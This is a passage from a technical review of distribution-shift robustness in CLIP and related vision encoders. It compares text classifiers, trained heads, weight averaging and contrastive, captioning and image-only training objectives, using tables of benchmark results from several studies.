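Prompts can also match a test set's own categories. Some ObjectNet classes have different names from their ImageNet counterparts, and using the ObjectNet names raises CLIP's accuracy by about 2.3 points. An ordinary ImageNet classifier can't adapt this way, so to find a "person" in video frames, researchers had to pool its scores for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. This advantage of text comes from defining the task better, not from recognising a given category more reliably.

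Fang and colleagues' experiment shows that the exact wording of the prompts isn't the source of CLIP's robustness. But because all of these prompts go through CLIP's text encoder, the experiment can't show whether class vectors made from text are more robust than vectors learned from labels.

### Replacing the text with a trained head

OpenAI made that comparison by training a linear probe on ImageNet, using the frozen image encoder of its best CLIP model. ImageNet accuracy rose 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, while average accuracy under shift fell slightly. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on the same model and also fine-tuned the whole network. The last column applies Andreassen and colleagues' trend to their results.

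| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 5.8 |
| Trained head | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | −0.1 |
| Average of text and trained head | 83.7 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 79.7 | 2.8 |
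| Average of original and fine-tuned network | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 1.8 |

The trained head gains 8.6 points on ImageNet and 5.3 on ImageNetV2, whose makers copied ImageNet's collection procedure. It loses between 1.6 and 3.7 points on the other four sets, and average accuracy under shift falls by only 0.8 points, from 73.4 to 72.6 per cent. On ImageNetV2 the model becomes more accurate but loses nearly all of its effective robustness, because the trend predicts a gain of about 10.8 points there for the same rise in ImageNet accuracy.

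On some other shifts, including those to drawings and sketches, CLIP's encoder keeps a large advantage even with this head, which was trained on photographs. Wortsman and colleagues also list a Noisy Student EfficientNet-B6 that scored 86.5 per cent on ImageNet but only 65.6 on ImageNet-R and 47.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP with a trained head was slightly less accurate on ImageNet but beat the EfficientNet by 19.7 points on ImageNet-R and 10.9 on ImageNet-Sketch.

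OpenAI also varied the number of labelled pictures used to fit the probe, from one per class to the full training set. With 16 per class, or about 16,000 in all, the probe matched the text classifier's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust. Because their accuracy was the same, the effect of random guessing on the measure can't explain this difference. Probes fitted to few pictures were still more robust than ordinary ImageNet models, but this advantage shrank as OpenAI added pictures. Some of that shrinkage may be an artefact of the probes becoming more accurate.

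### How robustness fades during training

Andreassen and colleagues tracked the loss of robustness during training. They took networks that Google had trained on JFT, its collection of 300 million labelled images, froze the encoders, and trained new heads on ImageNet. After each pass through the data, they measured accuracy on ImageNet and on a shifted set.

Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose to a peak partway through training and then disappeared, while accuracy on both test sets kept rising. Some effective robustness remained at the end of training on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, which agrees with the results for CLIP's trained head. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

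Replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error produced the same rise and fall. On CIFAR-10, six networks pretrained on ImageNet showed much the same pattern whether training updated the whole network or only its last layer. The decline therefore requires neither cross-entropy nor changes to the encoder.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the loss of effective robustness either. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 from ImageNet on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 69 to 39 per cent. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the new training kept accuracy at 63 per cent, but the network retained no more of its effective robustness. Keeping ImageNet's original categories while training on CIFAR-10 made no significant difference, and neither did gradually removing the easiest pictures.

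When fine-tuning updates the whole network, the damage to robustness depends heavily on the settings. Wortsman and colleagues compared two learning rates, which control the size of each weight update, on a smaller CLIP model. After ten passes over the training data, the two versions differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift, so someone choosing settings by ImageNet accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

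Training only the head can leave a model less robust than fine-tuning all of it. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains. Linear probes had the lowest robustness to shifted data, at 61 per cent, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73 per cent. For CLIP on ImageNet the order is reversed, perhaps because its frozen encoder already suits ImageNet's categories well, leaving less for full fine-tuning to improve.

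### Averaging the two models

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to recover much of the lost accuracy. They take the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and use

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ as the default. If only the head has changed, this averages the text vector and the trained vector for each class, which is the same as averaging the two classifiers' scores.

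Averaging the heads gives 83.7 per cent on ImageNet and an average of 75.9 per cent on the shifted sets, where it beats both of its components. Averaging the whole networks works even better, giving 86.8 and 76.9 per cent, compared with 86.2 and 68.6 for the fine-tuned network alone. Averaging networks trained from separate random weights usually gives accuracy no better than chance. It works here because fine-tuning starts from CLIP's own weights and apparently stays in a region where the models between the original and fine-tuned weights are also accurate.

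For the heads, the explanation is that each classifier tends to determine the prediction in the cases it handles better. The text classifier and the trained head make different mistakes, and the trained head is more confident on ImageNet while the text classifier is more confident under shift. When they disagree, the text classifier's prediction therefore prevails more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2.

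The text classifier is not always more accurate than a fine-tuned network under shift. On satellite photographs from a later period, it scored 23.8 per cent in the worst region, compared with 46.0 for the fine-tuned network and 49.5 for a model that averaged the two. Presumably CLIP learned little about the land uses in that test from its captions, and more from the labelled images used in fine-tuning.

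### Missing text or added ImageNet data

Unlike CLIP's text classifier, a head trained on ImageNet uses ImageNet's labelled pictures and no text. Either difference could explain the lost robustness. Text might produce better class vectors, because a name refers to a kind of thing rather than a particular set of photographs. Or the trained head might learn accidental features of ImageNet that other test sets lack. OpenAI suggested that a model can't exploit patterns specific to a dataset it never trained on, but acknowledged that its probe experiment did not settle the cause. Xue and colleagues' theory also predicts that a probe will lose robustness, because training on labels leads it to use spurious features.

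The term "zero-shot" covers both the use of text and the absence of ImageNet labels, but some classifiers have only one of these properties. Andreassen and colleagues tested a JFT-trained network on ImageNet by matching the categories of the two datasets and reusing the network's existing class vectors, so the classifier used no text encoder and no ImageNet labels. It was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the best zero-shot CLIP model but had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

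Wortsman and colleagues did the same with a JFT-trained vision transformer, and also trained a head for it on ImageNet. For the reverse case, which keeps the text but adds ImageNet data, they fine-tuned both encoders of BASIC-L, a larger Google model trained with CLIP's method, using a contrastive loss on half of ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and effective robustness is again calculated from Andreassen and colleagues' trend.

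| Model and classifier | Text classifier | ImageNet labels used | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names | Yes | No | 76.6 | 70.5 | 5.8 |
| CLIP, trained head | No | Yes | 85.2 | 75.8 | 0.3 |
| JFT, matched categories | No | No | 72.9 | 66.1 | 5.7 |
| JFT, trained head | No | Yes | 84.0 | 75.1 | 1.2 |
| BASIC-L, class names | Yes | No | 85.6 | 80.5 | 4.5 |
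| BASIC-L, contrastive fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | 87.5 | 79.8 | 1.1 |

In all three pairs, effective robustness is high without ImageNet labels and low with them. The JFT model had high effective robustness without a text classifier, and BASIC-L lost most of its effective robustness even though it kept its text classifier. At least on ImageNetV2, the added ImageNet data explain the loss much better than the lack of a text classifier does.

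The researchers found no match in JFT for 27 ImageNet classes and counted every picture of those classes as an error. This lowers both accuracies by the same proportion, which slightly inflates effective robustness. Leaving those classes out reduces the two JFT figures to about 5.2 and 0.1, which does not change the pattern. The BASIC-L comparison isolates the classifier's effect less well because fine-tuning also changed the image encoder.

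Text may help on the four shifted sets other than ImageNetV2. Averaged over these sets, replacing CLIP's text classifier with a trained head lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, from 74.2 to 71.8 per cent. For the JFT model, replacing the matched categories with a trained head raises accuracy by 0.5 points. Text may have given CLIP better class vectors for drawings and odd viewpoints. The category matching may also have been imperfect, which would have lowered the accuracy of the JFT model's original classifier and made the new head look better.

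These results cast doubt on older evidence from Taori and colleagues, who found no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 in a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images. Laboratories usually fine-tuned such networks on ImageNet before releasing them. If that happened here, the fine-tuning may have removed robustness gained from the larger dataset.

**Heads trained on varied images.** Fang and colleagues' YFCC model, which matched CLIP's robustness without a text encoder, belongs with the JFT result, although they trained the whole network on labels derived from YFCC captions rather than training a new head on a frozen encoder.

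A more direct test would freeze CLIP's image encoder and fit one head to labelled web pictures and another to the same number of ImageNet pictures. If the web-trained head were as robust as the text classifier at the same ImageNet accuracy, text would be unnecessary at test time. If both heads were less robust by a similar amount, the missing text would better explain the gap.

When the encoder is frozen, starting a linear head from CLIP's text vectors makes a lasting difference only if training stops early or includes a penalty for moving away from them. The usual training problem for such a head is convex, so training to completion leads to the same solution from any starting point.

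Wortsman and colleagues tried such a penalty, and they also trained heads partly to copy the text classifier's outputs. Both methods preserved some robustness at intermediate strengths, but neither was better than averaging the two heads. When they fine-tuned the whole network, average accuracy under shift fell from 73.4 to 68.6 per cent, even though they had started the last layer from the text vectors. OpenAI had tried a similar penalty with only a few labelled pictures, but tuning often led to a penalty so strong that the result was the same as the text classifier.

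CoOp learns prompts by replacing the words around a class name with trainable vectors. The text encoder still produces the class vectors, but they now also depend on ImageNet labels. Wortsman and colleagues compare CoOp with their averaged models, using 16 labelled images per class and the same CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Classifier | Labelled pictures per class | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
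| Text with OpenAI's templates | 0 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 48.2 |
| CoOp's learned prompts | 16 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 47.9 |
| Average of text and trained head | 16 | 73.0 | 77.6 | 49.1 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned network | 16 | 72.4 | 78.5 | 49.7 |

The learned prompts gain 3.4 points on ImageNet and lose 2.3 on ImageNet-R, even though the text encoder still produces the classifier. Trained heads show a similar but larger effect, which again suggests that the ImageNet data causes the loss. The averaged models show that training on labelled images doesn't have to cause such a loss if the classifier also stays close to the original text vectors.

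### Spurious features under text and trained heads

In *From What to How*, CLIP's text classifier resisted spurious features better than heads trained on ImageNet pictures, but it did worse when a class name was ambiguous or the picture contained misleading writing. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine. A trained head learns which one its label refers to from example pictures, so it doesn't depend on the word.

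The researchers' choice of test cases affects both results. They found the ambiguous names and the misleading writing by searching for a CLIP text classifier's mistakes, so those cases were bound to be hard for text classifiers. The spurious features included the 50 from earlier work on ImageNet, which a head trained on ImageNet is especially likely to have learned. The comparison also has the same confound as the probe experiments, because the trained heads differ from the text classifier in their data as well as in not using text.

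The same paper gives a medical example of how much the head's training data can matter. A linear classifier, trained to detect melanoma from the outputs of a CLIP model made for skin images, had learned to treat redness as a sign that a picture did not show melanoma. When the researchers made the test pictures redder, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while its accuracy on other pictures rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent.

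They then trained another head on the same encoder, but randomly shifted the encoder's outputs along the direction associated with redness. With this head, redder pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The new head had no more text than the old one, so making redness a less reliable clue in training was enough to remove most of the drop.

*Spuriosity Rankings* reports a similar result on ImageNet. It compares accuracy on pictures with strong spurious features and on pictures where those features are weak or absent, such as otters on land instead of in water. Fine-tuning only the classification heads on pictures with weak spurious features closed the gap with little loss in overall accuracy. A head trained on labels can therefore avoid relying on spurious features if those features do not help it classify its training pictures.

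### What an ImageNet probe can hide

A linear probe shows what a head can learn from an encoder's features on the probe's training data. If those data contain a spurious feature, the probe may use it even when the encoder represents the core feature separately. Two encoders of very different quality can then get the same score.

In an invented example with two classes, a good encoder outputs a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$. In the training data, both features average $1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 for $c$ and 0.5 for $s$. On this data, the best linear rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives $c + 4s$. A poor encoder outputs only the number $c + 4s$.

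A probe scores the same on both encoders, 98.7 per cent on the reference data and 53.9 per cent when the spurious feature $s$ no longer depends on the class. A head that used only $c$ would score 84.1 per cent on both test sets, but only the good encoder makes such a head possible. The probe does not reveal this difference because nothing in its training data rewards ignoring $s$.

CLIP and the JFT model suggest that this can happen in practice. Both had more than five points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with classifiers that used no ImageNet labels, but almost none with trained heads. From the probe results alone, both encoders might look much like ordinary ones, so similar probe scores are weak evidence that two encoders are equally robust. A large difference, such as CLIP's lead on ImageNet-R, is more informative because it remains after training on ImageNet.

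This is a particular problem for image-only encoders such as DINO, which need a trained head to classify images. A comparison with CLIP can use probes for both models, which may hide a difference, or a text classifier for CLIP alone, which changes the head along with the encoder. The weight-averaging tests in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) have the second problem. They used a text classifier for CLIP and a trained head for each encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, because those encoders had no zero-shot classifier.

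Fitting the same kind of head to each encoder on varied labelled images from outside ImageNet would avoid both problems. Another option is LiT, which Fang and colleagues mention. It trains a text encoder to match an already trained image encoder. This could give an image-only encoder a text classifier, although captions would have shaped that classifier.

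## Contrastive, captioning and image-only objectives on shared web images

If the training images determine how robust a model is, then CLIP, DINO and captioning models trained on the same web images should be about equally robust. Several teams have trained such models for comparison, but most wanted to find the best image encoder for systems that answer questions about images, so only some of their tests measure robustness.

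### How the training methods differ

CLIP learns by picking out a picture's caption from a batch of candidates. DINO uses neither text nor wrong candidates. It has two image networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, which process different crops of the same picture. Each network converts its crop into probabilities over a long list of learned reference vectors. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

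$$-\sum_k p_k^{\text{teacher}} \log p_k^{\text{student}},$$

which is smallest when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly and gives the student a steady target. The two networks could agree by giving the same output for every picture, and DINO adjusts the teacher's outputs to prevent this. DINOv2, a later version, combines this objective for whole images with one for individual patches, as *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025), a comparison of image and text encoders, explains.

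A masked autoencoder (MAE) also learns from images alone. It hides most of a picture's patches, encodes the rest, and trains a second network to reconstruct the missing pixels.

A captioning model uses the same image-caption pairs as CLIP, but it writes the caption instead of recognising it. A text decoder reads the image encoder's outputs and predicts the caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a caption with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the loss is

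$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, \text{image}).$$

Every word of the caption contributes to the captioning loss, whereas CLIP's loss requires only enough information to tell one caption from the others in the batch. Captioning also does not compare images with each other, so it does not depend on large batches.

### Contrastive training on ImageNet alone

Fang and colleagues tested several image-only models trained on ImageNet rather than on the shared web images, and all of them had little or no effective robustness. They included the contrastive model SimCLRv2, a successor to SimCLR; SimSiam, which matches two altered copies of a picture without using wrong candidates; and SwAV, which sorts pictures into clusters and predicts one copy's cluster from the other copy.

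A masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet did somewhat better, though still much less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues could not explain the difference. It is a small exception to their general conclusion, because the training method seems to have had some effect while the images stayed the same.

In the experiment, training on ImageNet's pictures with a contrastive loss did not produce CLIP's robustness. This result may not hold for the same methods trained on web pictures. On YFCC, SimCLR followed by training on caption-derived labels matched CLIP, which suggests that image-only training can work as well when the pictures are more varied.

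### CLIP and DINO on ten million web pictures

For *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a collection of captioned web images. They used a ViT-B/16, the same optimiser and learning rate, and 20 passes through the data for both models, but gave the captions only to CLIP. They then fitted linear probes to the frozen encoders.

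The table gives probe accuracies in per cent and drops in percentage points. For comparison, it includes the released models, OpenAI's CLIP and a DINO trained on ImageNet. The distance from the trend is calculated with the formula that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set built to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Test | CLIP, 10 million pictures | DINO, same pictures | Released CLIP | Released DINO |
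|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| Drop from ImageNet | 12.8 | 12.9 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Distance from the trend | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| Drop from CIFAR-10 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7 | 54.1 | 80.8 | 61.2 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 | 74.9 | 71.0 |
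| Flowers | 78.7 | 80.7 | 89.7 | 83.2 |

The two matched models lost almost exactly the same amount of accuracy on ImageNetV2. On CIFAR-10.1, DINO lost 1.8 points less than CLIP. But DINO started from a higher accuracy, and CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so the difference may well be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the training data determine robustness, in agreement with Fang and colleagues. This result is weaker than it seems because both matched models lie on the baseline trend, so neither has measurable effective robustness. Even the released CLIP is only 0.7 points above the trend here, although CLIP models with a text classifier are usually about six points above it. The likely reason is the linear probe, since a head trained on ImageNet can hide differences between encoders. The test was therefore unlikely to detect any advantage CLIP might have had.

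Both shifts are also mild. The makers of ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 tried to reproduce the original test sets, so neither contains many drawings or odd viewpoints. Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests that CLIP and DINO might differ more on such pictures. They looked for pairs of pictures that one encoder placed close together and the other placed far apart. The pairs that only CLIP placed together tended to show the same kind of object, or the same writing, in different styles, while the pairs that only DINO placed together tended to share colours and style.

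An encoder that groups pictures by style might have trouble matching a sketch of a dog to photographs of dogs. That would give CLIP an advantage on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but Liu and colleagues did not test this, and their measurements support only part of the idea. On pictures of different letters and digits, the average similarity was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO, so CLIP separated the symbols much better. On pictures of simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.497 for CLIP and 0.478 for DINO.

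The captions helped with cars and birds, where CLIP led by 20.6 and 9.3 points. Web captions probably often name a car's model, which gives CLIP something close to a label. But captions don't help with every fine distinction, since DINO was two points better on flowers.

### Two billion pictures and much larger models

Ten million images is a small training set by web standards. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used 2 billion images from the dataset behind MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They trained DINOv2 and masked autoencoders on the images alone, and CLIP on the images with their captions. The largest encoders had 7 billion parameters.

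They judged the encoders mainly by visual question answering, in which a system answers written questions about a picture. They froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B through a small adapter, and trained the adapter and language model on the same instructions for every encoder. The table gives average accuracy on 16 benchmarks and on two of the four categories that make up the average. One covers writing and charts, the other visual details and spatial layout. Every encoder in the table had processed two billion pictures.

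| Parameters | CLIP, average | DINOv2, average | MAE, average | CLIP, writing and charts | DINOv2, writing and charts | CLIP, detail and layout | DINOv2, detail and layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 36.5 | 23.3 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 36.8 | 28.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 59.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | not reported | 35.3 | 31.4 | 55.4 | 61.5 |

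CLIP's average score hardly changed with model size, while DINOv2's rose by almost five points and overtook CLIP's at 5 billion parameters. DINOv2 remained worse at reading text and charts. After processing eight billion images, the largest DINOv2 model improved to 39.4 per cent on text and chart tasks and 55.2 per cent on average.

DINOv2's lead over CLIP at 5 and 7 billion parameters is less than a point, and only the training images were the same for both methods. CLIP's batches were more than ten times as large, while DINOv2 used more compute per image because it processes several crops of each one. Fan and colleagues used each method's standard settings without retuning them for larger networks, so CLIP may have stopped improving because its settings no longer suited its size.

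Changing the pictures had a larger effect than removing the captions. DINOv2 models trained on ImageNet averaged only about 46 per cent, and larger networks did no better than small ones. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues kept only the 1.3 per cent of the web pictures that contained charts, tables or documents. A DINOv2 model with 2 billion parameters, trained repeatedly on this set, scored 40.4 per cent on writing and charts. The same network trained on all the pictures scored 26.8, and a CLIP model of the same size scored 36.1. Pictures of text can thus teach an encoder to read without captions. But the researchers did not train CLIP on the filtered pictures, so it is unclear whether CLIP would have gained as much.

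These results are consistent with the view that the training images matter most, but they come from question answering, not robustness tests. Fan and colleagues also tested the image-only encoders on ImageNet, on outlining objects and on estimating depth. These are standard tests without a deliberate shift. They tested the matched CLIP models only on question answering, so the study gives no accuracy drops to compare.

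### Captioning against contrastive training

The best evidence on whether the objective affects robustness comes from a comparison of captioning and contrastive training by Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023). *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* trained both kinds of model on one billion English image-text pairs from WebLI, a Google collection whose makers had removed copies of the test images. Each model processed nine billion examples, or nine passes through the data. The smaller captioning model had 192 million parameters and the smaller contrastive model had 197 million, and the two needed nearly the same computing time.

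The researchers also developed a variant called CapPa. In ordinary captioning, the decoder can often predict a later word from the earlier ones, so that word does little to train the image encoder. For three quarters of its training examples, CapPa hides all the words from the decoder, which then has to predict them all at once from the image alone.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of the frozen encoders on ImageNet and four of its shifted versions, using two kinds of head trained on ImageNet. For the captioning models, the linear probe uses the average of the encoder's outputs over all patches of an image. The head with learned pooling has a small attention layer that learns which patches to weight more heavily.

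| Encoder and training | Head | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, contrastive | Linear | 80.2 | 69.2 | 73.2 | 40.3 | 51.3 |
| ViT-B/16, CapPa | Linear | 78.3 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 22.1 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B/16, contrastive | Learned pooling | 82.6 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 37.2 | 50.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary captioning | Learned pooling | 81.6 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 32.3 | 45.8 |
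| ViT-B/16, CapPa | Learned pooling | 82.0 | 72.3 | 80.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 |
| ViT-L/14, contrastive | Linear | 84.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| ViT-L/14, CapPa | Linear | 83.0 | 73.1 | 81.1 | 41.6 | 53.8 |
| ViT-L/14, contrastive | Learned pooling | 85.9 | 76.7 | 84.9 | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| ViT-L/14, CapPa | Learned pooling | 85.8 | 76.8 | 86.1 | 54.5 | 56.6 |

With linear probes, contrastive training looks clearly more robust. The smaller contrastive model leads CapPa by only 1.9 points on ImageNet but by 18.2 on ImageNet-A and 7.6 on ObjectNet. With learned pooling, the smaller models are level on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and CapPa leads by 7.0 points on ImageNet-R and 4.3 on ImageNet-A. Between the larger models, CapPa keeps a small lead on ImageNet-R, and the contrastive model is slightly better on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

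The encoders are the same in both cases. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that linear probes favour contrastive encoders because contrastive training also ends in a linear layer, which encourages linearly separable features. A captioning decoder reads the outputs for all the patches and can select information from any of them, so captioning training doesn't force the encoder to put the useful information into their average. A researcher who used only linear probes would conclude that captioning makes models much less robust, even though most of the difference comes from the head.

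Even with learned pooling, neither captioning nor contrastive training is consistently better across the four shifts, and the differences are hard to attribute to the objective. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, CapPa's lead over ordinary captioning is larger than its lead over contrastive training, although both captioning methods predict the same words. Adding a hidden layer to the head lowered the smaller CapPa model's accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and 2.4 on ImageNet-A. Tschannen and colleagues chose each head's settings by accuracy on held-out ImageNet pictures, but Wortsman and colleagues found when fine-tuning CLIP that settings that do equally well on ImageNet can differ by several points under shift.

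On ImageNetV2, all nine rows are within about a point of the baseline trend, as expected for heads trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings and other renditions, the smaller CapPa model with learned pooling scored 80.9 per cent. The Noisy Student EfficientNet that Wortsman and colleagues list scored 65.6 per cent, though it was 4.5 points more accurate on ImageNet. A model can therefore have a large advantage on renditions without contrastive training. This fits the view that the advantage comes from the web images, although CapPa was also trained on their captions.

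Tschannen and colleagues also used the LiT method to train a new text encoder for each frozen image encoder, so that all the models could classify pictures without ImageNet labels. After training on 12 billion image-text pairs, the smaller CapPa model scored 70.2 per cent on ImageNet and the smaller contrastive model 70.0. The larger models scored 77.5 and 76.6 per cent, respectively. They report no results for these classifiers on the shifted test sets. Such results would allow a better comparison than those from the trained heads, which depend on ImageNet labels.

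OpenAI chose a contrastive loss because it was more efficient, but the study also qualifies this reason. In shorter training runs, Tschannen and colleagues found that captioning fell furthest behind in zero-shot accuracy with a ResNet-50, the kind of network OpenAI had used in its comparison. Vision transformers narrowed the gap, particularly those with smaller patches. *OpenVision 2* (2025) presents encoders trained only to generate captions and goes further, describing this training as often preferable for systems that combine images and text.

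### Combining the losses, and replacing softmax with sigmoid

MaMMUT adds a captioning loss to CLIP's contrastive loss. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) trained both models at many sizes on the same open datasets and fitted curves that predict error rate from compute. MaMMUT had a higher error rate than CLIP with little compute but a lower one with more. The same pattern held when they averaged results over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

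Nezhurina and colleagues describe this as stronger robustness at scale. However, they compare accuracy on the shifted sets, and MaMMUT's ImageNet accuracy also rises. Their ImageNetV2 results for fully trained ViT-L/14 models make it possible to separate robustness from ImageNet accuracy, again using Andreassen and colleagues' trend. All of these models use text classifiers, so training a head on ImageNet can't hide their robustness. Accuracies are in per cent.

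| Training pairs | Loss | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million | Contrastive | 75.5 | 69.8 | 6.4 |
| LAION-2B | Contrastive | 75.2 | 67.7 | 4.6 |
| MetaCLIP-2.5B | Contrastive | 79.2 | 72.6 | 4.9 |
| DataComp-1.4B | Contrastive | 79.2 | 72.1 | 4.3 |
| DataComp-1.4B | Contrastive and captioning | 80.3 | 73.8 | 4.6 |

On the same DataComp pairs, adding the captioning loss raises accuracy by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on ImageNetV2. Given the ImageNet gain, the trend between the two test sets predicts all but 0.3 points of the ImageNetV2 gain. That remainder is too small to distinguish from chance on 10,000 test images, and MaMMUT, the model with the added loss, also used about a fifth more compute. With the contrastive loss alone, effective robustness varies by about two points between datasets, much more than the difference associated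 with adding the captioning loss. Captions and training length also differed between those datasets, so the images may not explain all of the variation.

**Sigmoid against softmax.** CLIP's loss uses the softmax function, which makes all the captions in a batch compete for each picture. SigLIP, a widely used alternative, treats each of the $N^2$ pairs as a separate yes-or-no question. With $z_{ij} = 1$ for a correct pair and $-1$ for any other, its loss is

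$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(s_{ij}+b)}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity score and $b$ is a learned number that allows for the much larger number of wrong pairs. Wrong captions still push a picture's vector away, but the size of each push no longer depends on the other captions in the batch.

SigLIP's reputation comes partly from models that Google trained on private data. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained both SigLIP and CLIP on DataComp, SigLIP scaled about as well as CLIP on ImageNet, or slightly worse. Liu and colleagues found the same for question answering, where encoders trained on 10 million images averaged 40.8 per cent with SigLIP's sigmoid loss and 41.4 per cent with CLIP's loss. Neither team compared the two losses on shifted test sets. The losses are similar and gave similar results, so a large difference in robustness would be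 surprising.

### Equal robustness and equal usefulness

Equally robust encoders can differ greatly in their accuracy on other tasks. Liu and colleagues' CLIP and DINO lost the same amount of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP was far better at recognising cars. When Liu and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model, CLIP averaged 47.5 per cent on questions about text in images and DINO averaged 40.0 per cent. The car and text results, like Santurkar and colleagues' transfer tests, measure accuracy on other tasks rather than effective robustness.

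Similar scores in question answering don't necessarily indicate similar robustness. With 7 billion parameters, Fan and colleagues' CLIP and DINOv2 were less than a point apart on average, but CLIP led by about four points on writing and charts, while DINOv2 led by six on detail and layout. The language model had also been trained on millions of examples after the encoder was trained, which may hide weaknesses in the encoder much as a trained head does.

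Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, show how far performance on question answering can diverge from performance on image classification. They trained encoders with four objectives on the same collection of image-text pairs, using the same amount of compute for each. They measured each encoder's ImageNet accuracy with a probe, then trained it further together with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the classification and question-answering results in per cent.

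| Encoder training | ImageNet, before joint training | Question answering, after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (MetaCLIP) | 73.0 | 47.5 |
| Image-only (DINOv2's method) | 61.5 | 49.3 |
| Ordinary captioning | 72.0 | 48.3 |
| CapPa | 69.6 | 47.2 |
| None, the encoder starts from random weights | not tested | 49.0 |

In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the image-only encoder was the worst of the four on ImageNet but the best at question answering. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, DINO was about as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet. The results may differ because Brown and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computing, not the same number of passes through the data. Their image-only method processes ten crops of each picture, so it presumably got through fewer pictures.

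Brown and colleagues found that an encoder with no earlier training did almost as well at question answering as the best of the four, in a comparison that counted encoder training against the other models. With a larger language model, it did better than all the pretrained encoders they tested. In such a system, the joint training seems to matter more than the objective used to pretrain the encoder. The system's final score is therefore poor evidence of how robust that objective made the encoder.

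The evidence on robustness is strongest for methods that use captions. Tschannen and colleagues tested captioning on four distribution shifts, and Nezhurina and colleagues used text classifiers to test the effect of adding a captioning loss. For image-only training on web images, Liu and colleagues tested two mild shifts with probes that could hide a difference, while Fan and colleagues and Brown and colleagues focused on question answering. Fang and colleagues' YFCC model still comes closest to a direct test on drawings and unusual viewpoints. It was first trained with SimCLR but needed class names from captions to classify images.

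## Are the comparisons fair, and does the measure decide the answer?

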